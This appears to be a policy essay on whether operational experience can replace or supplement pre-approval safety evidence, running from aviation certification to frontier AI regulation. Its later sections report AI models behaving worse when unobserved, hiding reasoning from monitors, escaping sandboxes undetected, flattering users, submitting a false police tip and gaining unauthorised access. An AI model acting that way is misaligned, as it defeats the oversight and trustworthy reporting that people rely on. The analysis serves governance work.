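The ethical objection to gathering safety evidence in service is that the people at risk have not agreed to it. In a drug trial, volunteers give consent, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and rules usually exist for stopping early. A pedestrian in front of a test car has none of these protections. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of waiting for evidence from service, although its faulty software did not use machine learning. After a crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, the FAA warned crews and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing prepared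 a software fix. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people.

Supporters of early release reply that delay also kills people. In a 2017 RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they modelled. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that somebody already knows the cars are 10% safer, which requires evidence gathered before release.

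Suppose a fleet will drive a billion miles a year, over which human drivers would cause 10 deaths. There is an 80% chance that the system would cause 5 deaths and a 20% chance that it would cause 30. Releasing it for a year would lead to 10 deaths on average, the same as leaving the driving to humans. If monitoring could identify a bad system after a month and its journeys were returned to human drivers, the average would fall to 6.3.

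The case for early release therefore depends heavily on how quickly somebody can detect a bad system and stop it. Deaths alone are too rare for this, since an alarm at three or more deaths in a month would catch the bad system only 46% of the time. The monitoring would have to use injuries, which are about 70 times as common on US roads. Even if total deaths fall, some of those who die would have survived under the old arrangement. That may be acceptable, but a public authority should make that choice, not the company that profits from the release.

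### From a record to an approval

Even if the first four steps were sound, the fifth would not follow, because an authority has to decide whether to expose people to a product before the product has a service record. It can approve the product in stages and use each stage as evidence for the next, but approval of the first stage still rests on evidence gathered before release.

An authority also has less freedom to act once a product is in wide use. Withdrawing a detector from thousands of aircraft disrupts airlines and passengers, whereas refusing to approve a new one mainly delays its maker. The authority may therefore tolerate an error rate that it would have rejected at the start.

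Replacing evidence gathered before approval with operational experience is easier to justify where errors do little harm. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. A company could reasonably learn how good such a tool is by using it. Service experience cannot replace the evidence needed for the first release of a new component whose errors could injure people.

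### Four roles for service experience

Replacing prior evidence is only one of the things a service record can do, and regulators accept some of the others much more readily.

| Role | Use of the record | Position under current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | Fills a gap in the evidence needed for approval | Possible for some conventional software and narrowly specified elements; EASA's Issue 02 offers no such route for learned components |
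| Supplementing | Adds confidence to evidence that already exists | Allowed, including for learned components under Issue 02 |
| Extending | Supports wider use of an approved product | Established for twin-engine airliners |
| Revoking | Justifies restricting or withdrawing a product | Allowed almost everywhere, through directives, recalls and corrective action |

US law on medical devices comes close to allowing operational experience to replace evidence gathered before approval. When the FDA reviews the highest-risk devices, it must consider whether controls after approval could reduce the effectiveness data it needs beforehand, but this rule does not cover safety data. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market by a different route, so the rule has limited effect on learned components. The question hardly arises for US cars, which need no prior approval.

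Revoking an approval takes far less data than granting one. Suppose a maker claims at most one failure in 10 million hours, and the first failure comes within 100,000 hours. If the claim were true, the chance of a failure that early would be only 1%. An authority can therefore doubt the claim after a single failure, although confirming it would take 30 million failure-free hours. An authority can also withdraw approval without proving a failure rate if an investigation finds a dangerous fault.

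### Service history in aviation software

The aviation software standard DO-178B defined product service history as a continuous period in which software runs in a known environment while somebody records successive failures. A maker could offer this history as an alternative way to meet one or more of the standard's objectives, which numbered 66 for the most critical software. The current standard, DO-178C, keeps this option.

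Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, which they wrote for the FAA, list the six things on which acceptance depends:

- control over software versions
- effective reporting of problems
- stability and maturity of the software
- similarity between the old environment and the new one
- the actual error rate
- the effect of modifications

Using service history to replace evidence gathered before approval "has proved extremely problematic", largely because makers struggled to show that their data were relevant and sufficient. An industry group working on ground systems tried to set a minimum length of service for each level of criticality but could not agree. The proposals relied on software reliability theory, which some members considered immature. Makers also tend to turn to service history when their development records are incomplete, so they may need several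 other kinds of evidence to fill the remaining gaps.

In 2016, applicants still rarely used service history as evidence. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, turned the existing guidance into a series of questions about criticality, novelty, complexity and the effect of faults on users. Any unfavourable answer should make the applicant reconsider whether the data are suitable, and most paths through the questions end with the applicant discarding the service history. As an alternative, Mutuel and colleagues propose looking at the whole system and setting a minimum period of service for each assurance level. Their report was research for the FAA and did not set FAA policy.

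Some of these checks are strict for a learned component, but the comparison of environments is too lenient. A component that is retrained often would fail the stability test, and unnoticed misses would make the problem reports unreliable. To compare environments, an applicant looks at things such as connections to other equipment, operating modes, data rates and the allowed range of inputs. A camera over snow sends the same range of pixel values at the same rate as a camera over farmland, so the detector could pass this comparison even if its miss rate were ten times as high over snow as over farmland.

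Operational experience can also count as evidence for the process that produced the software. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* allows a company to reuse an older development process only if the process has no known deficiencies and the company has used it for software in a certified product at the same level of criticality or higher. A company such as Waymo, which updates its software often, might find a precedent like this more useful than one about a single version. It would still need to test each new version, since the same process produced the release whose cars drove past stopped school buses.

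### Proven in use under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general safety standard for electronic control systems, used in industries such as chemical manufacturing. It lets a designer treat an element as "proven in use" if documented experience shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The element must have a clearly restricted and specified function, and the designer must analyse any difference between its past and future conditions of use.

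The requirement for a specified function is the main obstacle for a traffic detector. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image, even though the task of finding aircraft is easy to understand. Some networks do meet the requirement. One test case from Galibert and colleagues was a collision avoidance system for drones in which a network has to reproduce existing lookup tables, so engineers can check its output against every entry. But engineers can test such a network so thoroughly in advance that it hardly needs a service record.

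In its overview of techniques, IEC 61508 describes field experience as at least ten systems in different applications, with 100,000 operating hours and a year of service. If no failure occurs, that many hours support a failure rate of about one in 33,000 hours. For a function in continuous operation, even the standard's lowest safety level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Field experience must therefore be combined with other measures.

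### Twin-engine airliners and the Boeing 777

Long-distance flights by twin-engine airliners are probably the best precedent for extending an approval. From 1953, US rules kept most twins within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft with a good record, and in 1988 it allowed 180. Under current US rules, an aircraft and engine combination qualifying on its record must have flown at least 250,000 engine hours. Its engines may shut down in flight at most 0.05 times per 1,000 hours for 120-minute routes, and 0.02 times for 180-minute routes.

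At the stricter limit, an engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours, so 250,000 engine hours would produce about five shutdowns. That is enough for a rough estimate of the rate, and crews notice every shutdown. The greater danger is losing both engines. One engine or the other shuts down once in 25,000 flight hours, and the chance that the remaining engine also fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 in 50,000, so a double failure would occur about once in 417 million flight hours.

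Nobody had demonstrated that figure by flying. Doing so at 95% confidence would take about 1.25 billion flight hours without a double failure, 10,000 times the required experience. The calculation reaches the figure with less experience by assuming that the engines fail independently, but sometimes they do not. In August 2001 a fuel leak stopped both engines of an Air Transat A330 over the Atlantic, and the crew glided to the Azores.

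This reasoning would give much less support for a learned component, because copies of the same network make the same mistakes and many of those go unnoticed.

For the Boeing 777, evidence gathered before approval replaced service experience, a reversal of the usual order. The FAA approved the aircraft for 180-minute routes in May 1995, before its first passenger flight. By then, Boeing had flown one aircraft on about 1,000 flights that imitated airline service, and the engine had completed 3,000 simulated flights on the ground.

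The flights alone could not have established the shutdown rate. If each had lasted three hours without a shutdown, the two engines would have run for a combined 6,000 hours. That would support an upper limit of 0.5 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, 25 times the permitted rate. The approval also relied on decades of knowledge about why engines shut down, so Boeing and the engine maker could review the causes on earlier aircraft and design against them. US rules now include this route to approval, with closer reporting of problems in early service.

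Experience with the 777 suggests that service records for learned components are most valuable when engineers use them to find out why a system fails. A catalogue of the conditions in which past detectors missed aircraft would help engineers test every later detector, whereas 300,000 uneventful hours are evidence about only one version.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the component runs on a real aircraft, car or hospital system but controls nothing. It receives live inputs, and engineers compare its outputs, which the pilots, drivers or doctors do not see, with what happened. The cases are real, and the component's mistakes harm nobody, provided the equipment does not interfere with anything else. Shadow operation is the most convincing answer to the ethical objection, and a maker can do it before approval.

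The trial of Google's mammography AI in two London screening services ran the AI in shadow mode, without letting it affect patients' care, and quickly exposed an unsuitable threshold. But if the AI would have recalled a woman and the human readers did not, she had no further tests, so nobody could tell straight away whether the AI had found a cancer or raised a false alarm. Shadow logs have this gap because the outcomes in them come from decisions people made without the component.

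This matters more when the component would control something. Suppose a network that would steer a car makes a wrong choice at one step in 10,000 along the path that a human driver takes. A log of 1,000 steps then contains 0.1 errors on average. If the network were steering, its first error could take the car somewhere the human would never have gone, and in the worst case every later choice would be wrong too. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task. With an error rate ε and *T* steps, the worst case is roughly:

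ε*T*²/2 = 0.0001 × 1,000²/2 = 50 errors

A good controller recovers from small mistakes, and its figure stays close to 0.1. The shadow log cannot show where the real figure lies between 0.1 and 50, because the human driver kept the car out of the situations that would reveal it. Simulation can reproduce some of those situations, but only as well as it predicts how other drivers would react.

An advisory traffic detector avoids most of this problem because its output barely affects the next image, but it does affect the pilot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector misses 2% of aircraft and a pilot looking out of the window would see 60% of those. Together they would miss 0.8%. If pilots come to trust the display and look out less, they might see only 30% of the aircraft it misses, and the combined miss rate would rise to 1.4%. Shadow operation could measure the detector's 2% accurately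 but would not reveal this change, because the pilots in the trial never saw the display.

### Staged release

Staged release gives the component real authority but limits the harm it can do. The maker can restrict the number of products in use, the conditions in which they operate or the decisions they can make without a person. The maker relaxes one of these limits when the previous stage has gone well. Unlike shadow operation, staged release shows how people respond to the component and what its actions lead to.

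Smaller stages limit how many failures each stage could produce, but more stages are needed to reach the same number of hours. By the rule of three, a product that has run for *t* hours without a failure could still produce up to 3*s*/*t* failures on average in the next *s* hours. If each stage adds 10% to the hours already run, that limit is 0.3 failures per stage, and growing from 1,000 hours to 300,000 takes 60 stages. Doubling the hours at each stage takes only nine stages, but raises the limit to three failures per stage. If a failure might kill someone, the maker would need strong evidence from other sources to justify the faster schedule.

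The calculation also assumes that the next stage resembles the previous one. Adding aircraft at the same flying schools changes the operating conditions much less than expanding to a country with snow, even if both add the same number of hours. A maker that enlarges the fleet and introduces new conditions at the same time will have trouble working out which change caused a problem.

### EASA's position

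For learned components in aviation, Issue 02 gives service experience a supplementary role. Under Objective SRM-01, an applicant that has planned its other evidence must decide whether enough risk remains to require an extra layer of protection. EASA lists five considerations:

- how well the applicant has covered the explainability objectives
- how well it has covered learning assurance, the objectives on data, training and testing
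- "relevant in-service experience, if any"
- how much the system does without a person
- how critical its function is

The extra layer could be a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup system, or a switch that lets the pilot turn the function off. A good service record could help an applicant argue that the layer is unnecessary. EASA allows the layer to compensate for partly met objectives on explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or information security. Under SRM-01, an applicant therefore cannot offer flight hours instead of a safety assessment.

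EASA does not define "relevant" or set a number of hours. The six conditions for software service history would be a sensible starting point, with a seventh requiring the inputs to have a similar statistical distribution.

Proposed Issue 03 may go further. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blogger's summary, the draft allows for service experience and for "shadow operations" that gather real-world data. The summary does not specify what credit an applicant would get, and EASA mentions neither idea in its announcement of the draft. If the summary is right, the change would probably make realistic evidence easier to collect before a component receives authority. Operational data would then support the approval itself, and the evidence would not be postponed until afterwards.

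In the September conference paper, EASA states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and promises to update its guidance in light of operational experience. Both statements, and its plan to revisit the limit on critical functions, are consistent with a policy of extending permission as operational experience accumulates.

### Continuous assurance

Several researchers now argue that makers need not choose between evidence gathered before approval and evidence from service. Makers of critical systems often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its support. In continuous assurance, the maker keeps that argument up to date for as long as the product is in use.

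*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to the established certification process, so that the original verification continues into service. Zheng and colleagues more specifically suggest giving each learned component a written contract. The contract would list the assumptions under which the component should work, such as sensor quality and operating conditions, and the properties its outputs should have. Engineers would keep numbered versions of these contracts and revise them as the model, its data and the evidence from operation change.

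For the traffic detector, one assumption could be that low sun makes up less than 24% of encounters, the share at which the safety margin ran out in the earlier example. The flying school's figure of 30% would violate that assumption. The maker would then know which claim was no longer supported, even if no pilot had reported a miss. An ordinary approval file contains the same claim, but nobody has to reopen it when low-sun encounters become more common.

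A maker that can revise its safety case can also weaken it. If the miss rate rises from 2% to 3%, the maker might retrain the network or change the contract to allow 3%. Keeping old versions of the case lets an authority find such a change if it looks for it. A better protection would be to let the maker tighten limits in the approved case freely but require the authority's agreement before it relaxes any.

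Evidence for continuous assurance is still limited. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* presents a conceptual framework. It also discusses a review of 329 publications on AI safety assurance, most of them about self-driving cars, which found no unified framework for the whole life of a system. Zheng and colleagues list certification over the life cycle among the unsolved problems in their research agenda. The simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles described earlier shows that software can update part of a safety argument during operation, but the simulation started from failure probabilities that engineers had estimated in advance.

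## Whether the approach transfers to general-purpose frontier models

Continuous assurance starts from a written claim about what a component should do. Such a claim is hard to write for a general-purpose model, because the same model can write software, answer medical questions and negotiate with suppliers. Customers also use these models in products the developer has never seen. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser.

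### Five assumptions behind certification

Certification and the monitoring that follows it depend on five assumptions, all of which roughly hold for the traffic detector:

- The detector has a declared purpose and domain: finding other aircraft, in daylight, at least 300 feet above the ground.
- The version in use is the version that the authority approved.
- Failure is measurable, because either an aircraft was there or it wasn't.
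- An authority independent of the maker can refuse or withdraw approval.
- The detector does not react to being watched, so it processes an image the same way on a test bench and in flight.

A frontier model's usage policy is the closest thing it has to a declared domain, but the policy only bans some uses and does not describe the conditions in which the model is reliable. Without such a description, a test set has no distribution *P* to represent, so a measured error rate applies only to the tests themselves. Heidy Khlaaf argued in 2023 that developers of general AI systems should define operational design domains for them, because risks are hard to assess except against a concrete use. A company can define such a domain for a coding assistant that works only on the company's files, but the resulting evidence does not cover the model's other uses.

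The weights of a named release are usually fixed, like the detector's. But a model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation), tools, safety filters and the software that runs it, all of which companies change between releases. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain a copy, and the developer cannot see or recall the copies.

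Failures are measurable for some tasks, such as writing code that has to pass a test, but for others the output alone does not show whether anything went wrong. In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the example of a phishing email. Its text may be an ordinary business message, and only the sender's purpose makes it part of a fraud. The worst possible harms, such as help with a biological weapon, are measurable but might happen only once. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe support only the claim that catastrophes happen less than once a year on average.

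No US authority has to approve a frontier model before release. Outside evaluators often get access to models before release, but Apollo Research (2026), which does such evaluations, notes that companies have provided this access voluntarily. EU law gives regulators more power, though mostly after release.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are separate from the monitoring duties for high-risk systems.

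The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released versions of their models.

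Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code therefore lists harms to prevent instead of conditions in which the product should work. This makes it possible to monitor a model that has no declared purpose, but it leaves out most ordinary errors, such as poor medical advice.

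The Code handles change better than aviation's Part 21 in one respect. A signatory writes a report on each model explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the explanation no longer holds. A change in how people use the model can require an update even if the weights stay the same, whereas Part 21's rules on changes cover only the design.

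Signatories must send a first report within 2 days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They must also assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. EASA's provision ORG-03 has a similar purpose.

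The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But providers do not need its approval to release a model, so its role is more like that of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, than EASA's.

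### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

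Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve an injury, a death or a catastrophe. Even without such harm, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must therefore report some near misses, which Article 73 of the AI Act does not require for high-risk systems.

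Under both the Code and SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. A company that takes six months to notice an incident can still report it on time, so the deadlines provide no incentive to look harder for incidents.

### A flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later explained in two blog posts that it had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals determine which answers training reinforces, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

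The model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the results were positive. Complaints spread within days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

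OpenAI noticed this fault quickly because users could see it in ordinary conversations, and could correct it quickly because it controlled every copy of the model. User ratings would have been a poor way to detect the fault. The update had trained the model to get more thumbs-ups, so a rise in approval could have looked like success.

### Faults outside the model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's model, had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to the equipment and software that ran the model. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers configured for a version that could handle longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other faults, which began in late August, interfered with how the system chose each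 word. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Anthropic's tests did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Complaints eventually became frequent enough to prompt an investigation, and Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

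Drift tests need many samples to detect a small drop in an average, which helps explain the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model normally succeeds at 80% of tasks but at only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the average success rate falls to 79.84%. A drift test with the usual error rates (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection) would need about 390,000 graded tasks to detect that drop. If 16% of requests were affected, it would need about 1,000. As in the flying school's case, the average hides a severe problem for a few users, so the provider should test each type of server separately.

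### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was in an automated test in which it invented and carried out tasks on random webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing that it might have seen someone near the scene of a real killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a wrongly submitted form among four categories of unintended behaviour.

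Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip because their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) carries their statement). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

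This fault went unnoticed for much longer than the two from 2025, although it was the best documented of the three. A missed aircraft often leaves no trace, whereas Anthropic's logs held the full text of the tip from the first day. The company had no check that would pick it out. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic introduced after other incidents that summer. It blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also looks for unexpected internet access, but the test with random webpages had internet access by design.

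Under today's rules, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have had to report any of these three faults. The faults caused no known death, serious injury or disruption of infrastructure, and none involved a model deceiving its developer to escape control.

### Models that recognise tests

A frontier model can sometimes tell that it is in a test, and may then behave differently. None of the components covered so far, including the traffic detector, can do this. The best precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise the standard laboratory test and to run their emission controls fully only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and the EU later added a road test to its approval procedure. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that function deliberately,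 but training can give a frontier model the ability to behave differently in tests even though developers mostly do not want this.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks this as part of "monitorability". In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the term means how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report of 2 December, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

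- **Recognising tests:** In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation.
- **Reasoning without writing:** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning sees nothing of this work.
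- **Evading a monitor:** AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

The last figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

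A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed test awareness linked to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

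One direct way to test whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is being measured is to run the same task with and without that hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

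If the effect is real, larger test sets cannot correct for it. Suppose a model misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and that it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations and 10% of real tasks. It will then misbehave in about 8% of evaluations and 31% of real tasks. More test runs would only make the developer more confident in the 8% figure. In distribution-shift terms, the input that matters is evidence of testing, which differs between nearly every test and real use.

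Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real, uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore want evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Newer models did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

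Evidence from service is more valuable when a model can recognise tests, because only real tasks are certain not to be tests. That evidence is still limited, because a model may react to being monitored in service. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they are told they are being monitored. Companies therefore have reason to combine several checks. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists OpenAI's checks as fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, and agents that search for misbehaviour.

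### Approval regimes and updated safety cases

Some researchers want a regulator for frontier models that works like the FDA. *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes one version. A developer would have to satisfy the regulator at several stages of development and release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The comparison with medicines partly answers the objection about open-ended use, because US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for purposes that the FDA never reviewed. The agency therefore already regulates products whose uses it can't fully list. But a doctor has to prescribe the drug for each new use, whereas anyone with an account can give a frontier model a new task.

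In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed that developers of frontier models keep their safety cases up to date with data from deployment. They borrowed safety performance indicators from the standards for self-driving cars. Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case, so the developer knows which claim to re-examine when a value is bad. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to use the model for cyberattacks. The developer could stage attacks against the live system every month. Catching all of 59 independent attempts would support the claim at 95% confidence. One miss would weaken the claim enough to justify more tests.

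The developer has to measure the whole process, from the monitor to the human reviewer. Companies already test their monitors with artificial transcripts of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag them. It does not publish how often a flagged transcript gets through the later filters to a human reviewer. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks and the filters discard half of those, reviewers see only 45% of the attacks.

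### Failures that are rare, shared and permanent

Sceptics think these proposals borrow methods that work only when failures are frequent, independent and recoverable. Crashes with injuries were frequent enough to show that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, but the most severe harms from a frontier model might happen once or never. Failures are not independent either, because if somebody publishes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, an attack that worked once in a million attempts can work for everyone the same day. The results of the 59 staged attacks would be little help in estimating that risk. Some failures are also irreversible. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made its model flatter users in a day, but nobody can withdraw weapon instructions or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

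AISI's sandbox figures illustrate how much this depends on the harm. If an action monitor misses 45% of escapes, the chance that it misses all of five independent escapes is under 2%, so it would soon reveal that a model tries to escape. But if one escape could do irreversible damage, a 45% chance of missing the first one is far too high to rely on the monitor alone.

The sceptics are therefore right about catastrophic harms, for which the main evidence has to come before release. A developer might show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards withstand determined attackers. Test awareness makes both harder to show, because a model that recognises a test could hide an ability. The sceptics' objection applies much less to the problems that companies have found in service. Flattery, degraded answers and unwanted form submissions were all recoverable, and the first two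 were frequent.

### The elements that carry over

Version control transfers to frontier models almost unchanged, provided that the record covers the system prompt, tools, safety filters, server settings and the software that selects each word, as well as the weights. An engineer can then find out which combination produced a bad answer. Anthropic's 2025 faults would not appear in a record of the model file alone. After those faults, Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which would help to catch a fault that affects only some servers.

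Change classification also carries over, but the size of a change is an even worse guide to its effect than it is for the traffic detector. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies another provider's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. That threshold may work for assigning legal responsibility, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. Adding a reward signal takes hardly any compute by comparison, and it was enough to make GPT-4o sycophantic. A better rule would require a developer to compare the old and new versions on the same tasks whenever it changes the reward signals, system prompt, tools or safeguards. Something like the FDA's predetermined change control plans could cover routine changes, with fixed acceptance tests that include tests for sycophancy.

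Incident reporting transfers well to frontier models if it covers near misses. Once somebody has described a behaviour, developers can search their logs for more cases, which an avionics maker without stored images cannot do, so a report from one company could lead others to find similar cases within days. At present, the company mostly decides what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations affected by its models' unintended actions, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave fewer details as a result. A confidential report to an authority would not need to omit this information.

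Outside access matters more for frontier models than in aviation, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed this in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January, in the missed set. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no further cases as serious. Reading those 9.2 million at a minute each would take a person about 90 working years, so some automated review is unavoidable. But a model that reviews transcripts from related models may share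 their blind spots, much as a second copy of the traffic detector would.

Access is useful only if the evaluators are competent and free to report unfavourable findings. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed a scoring system for outside evaluators with experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the provider. Financial independence will be hard to achieve while providers choose and pay the people who examine their models.
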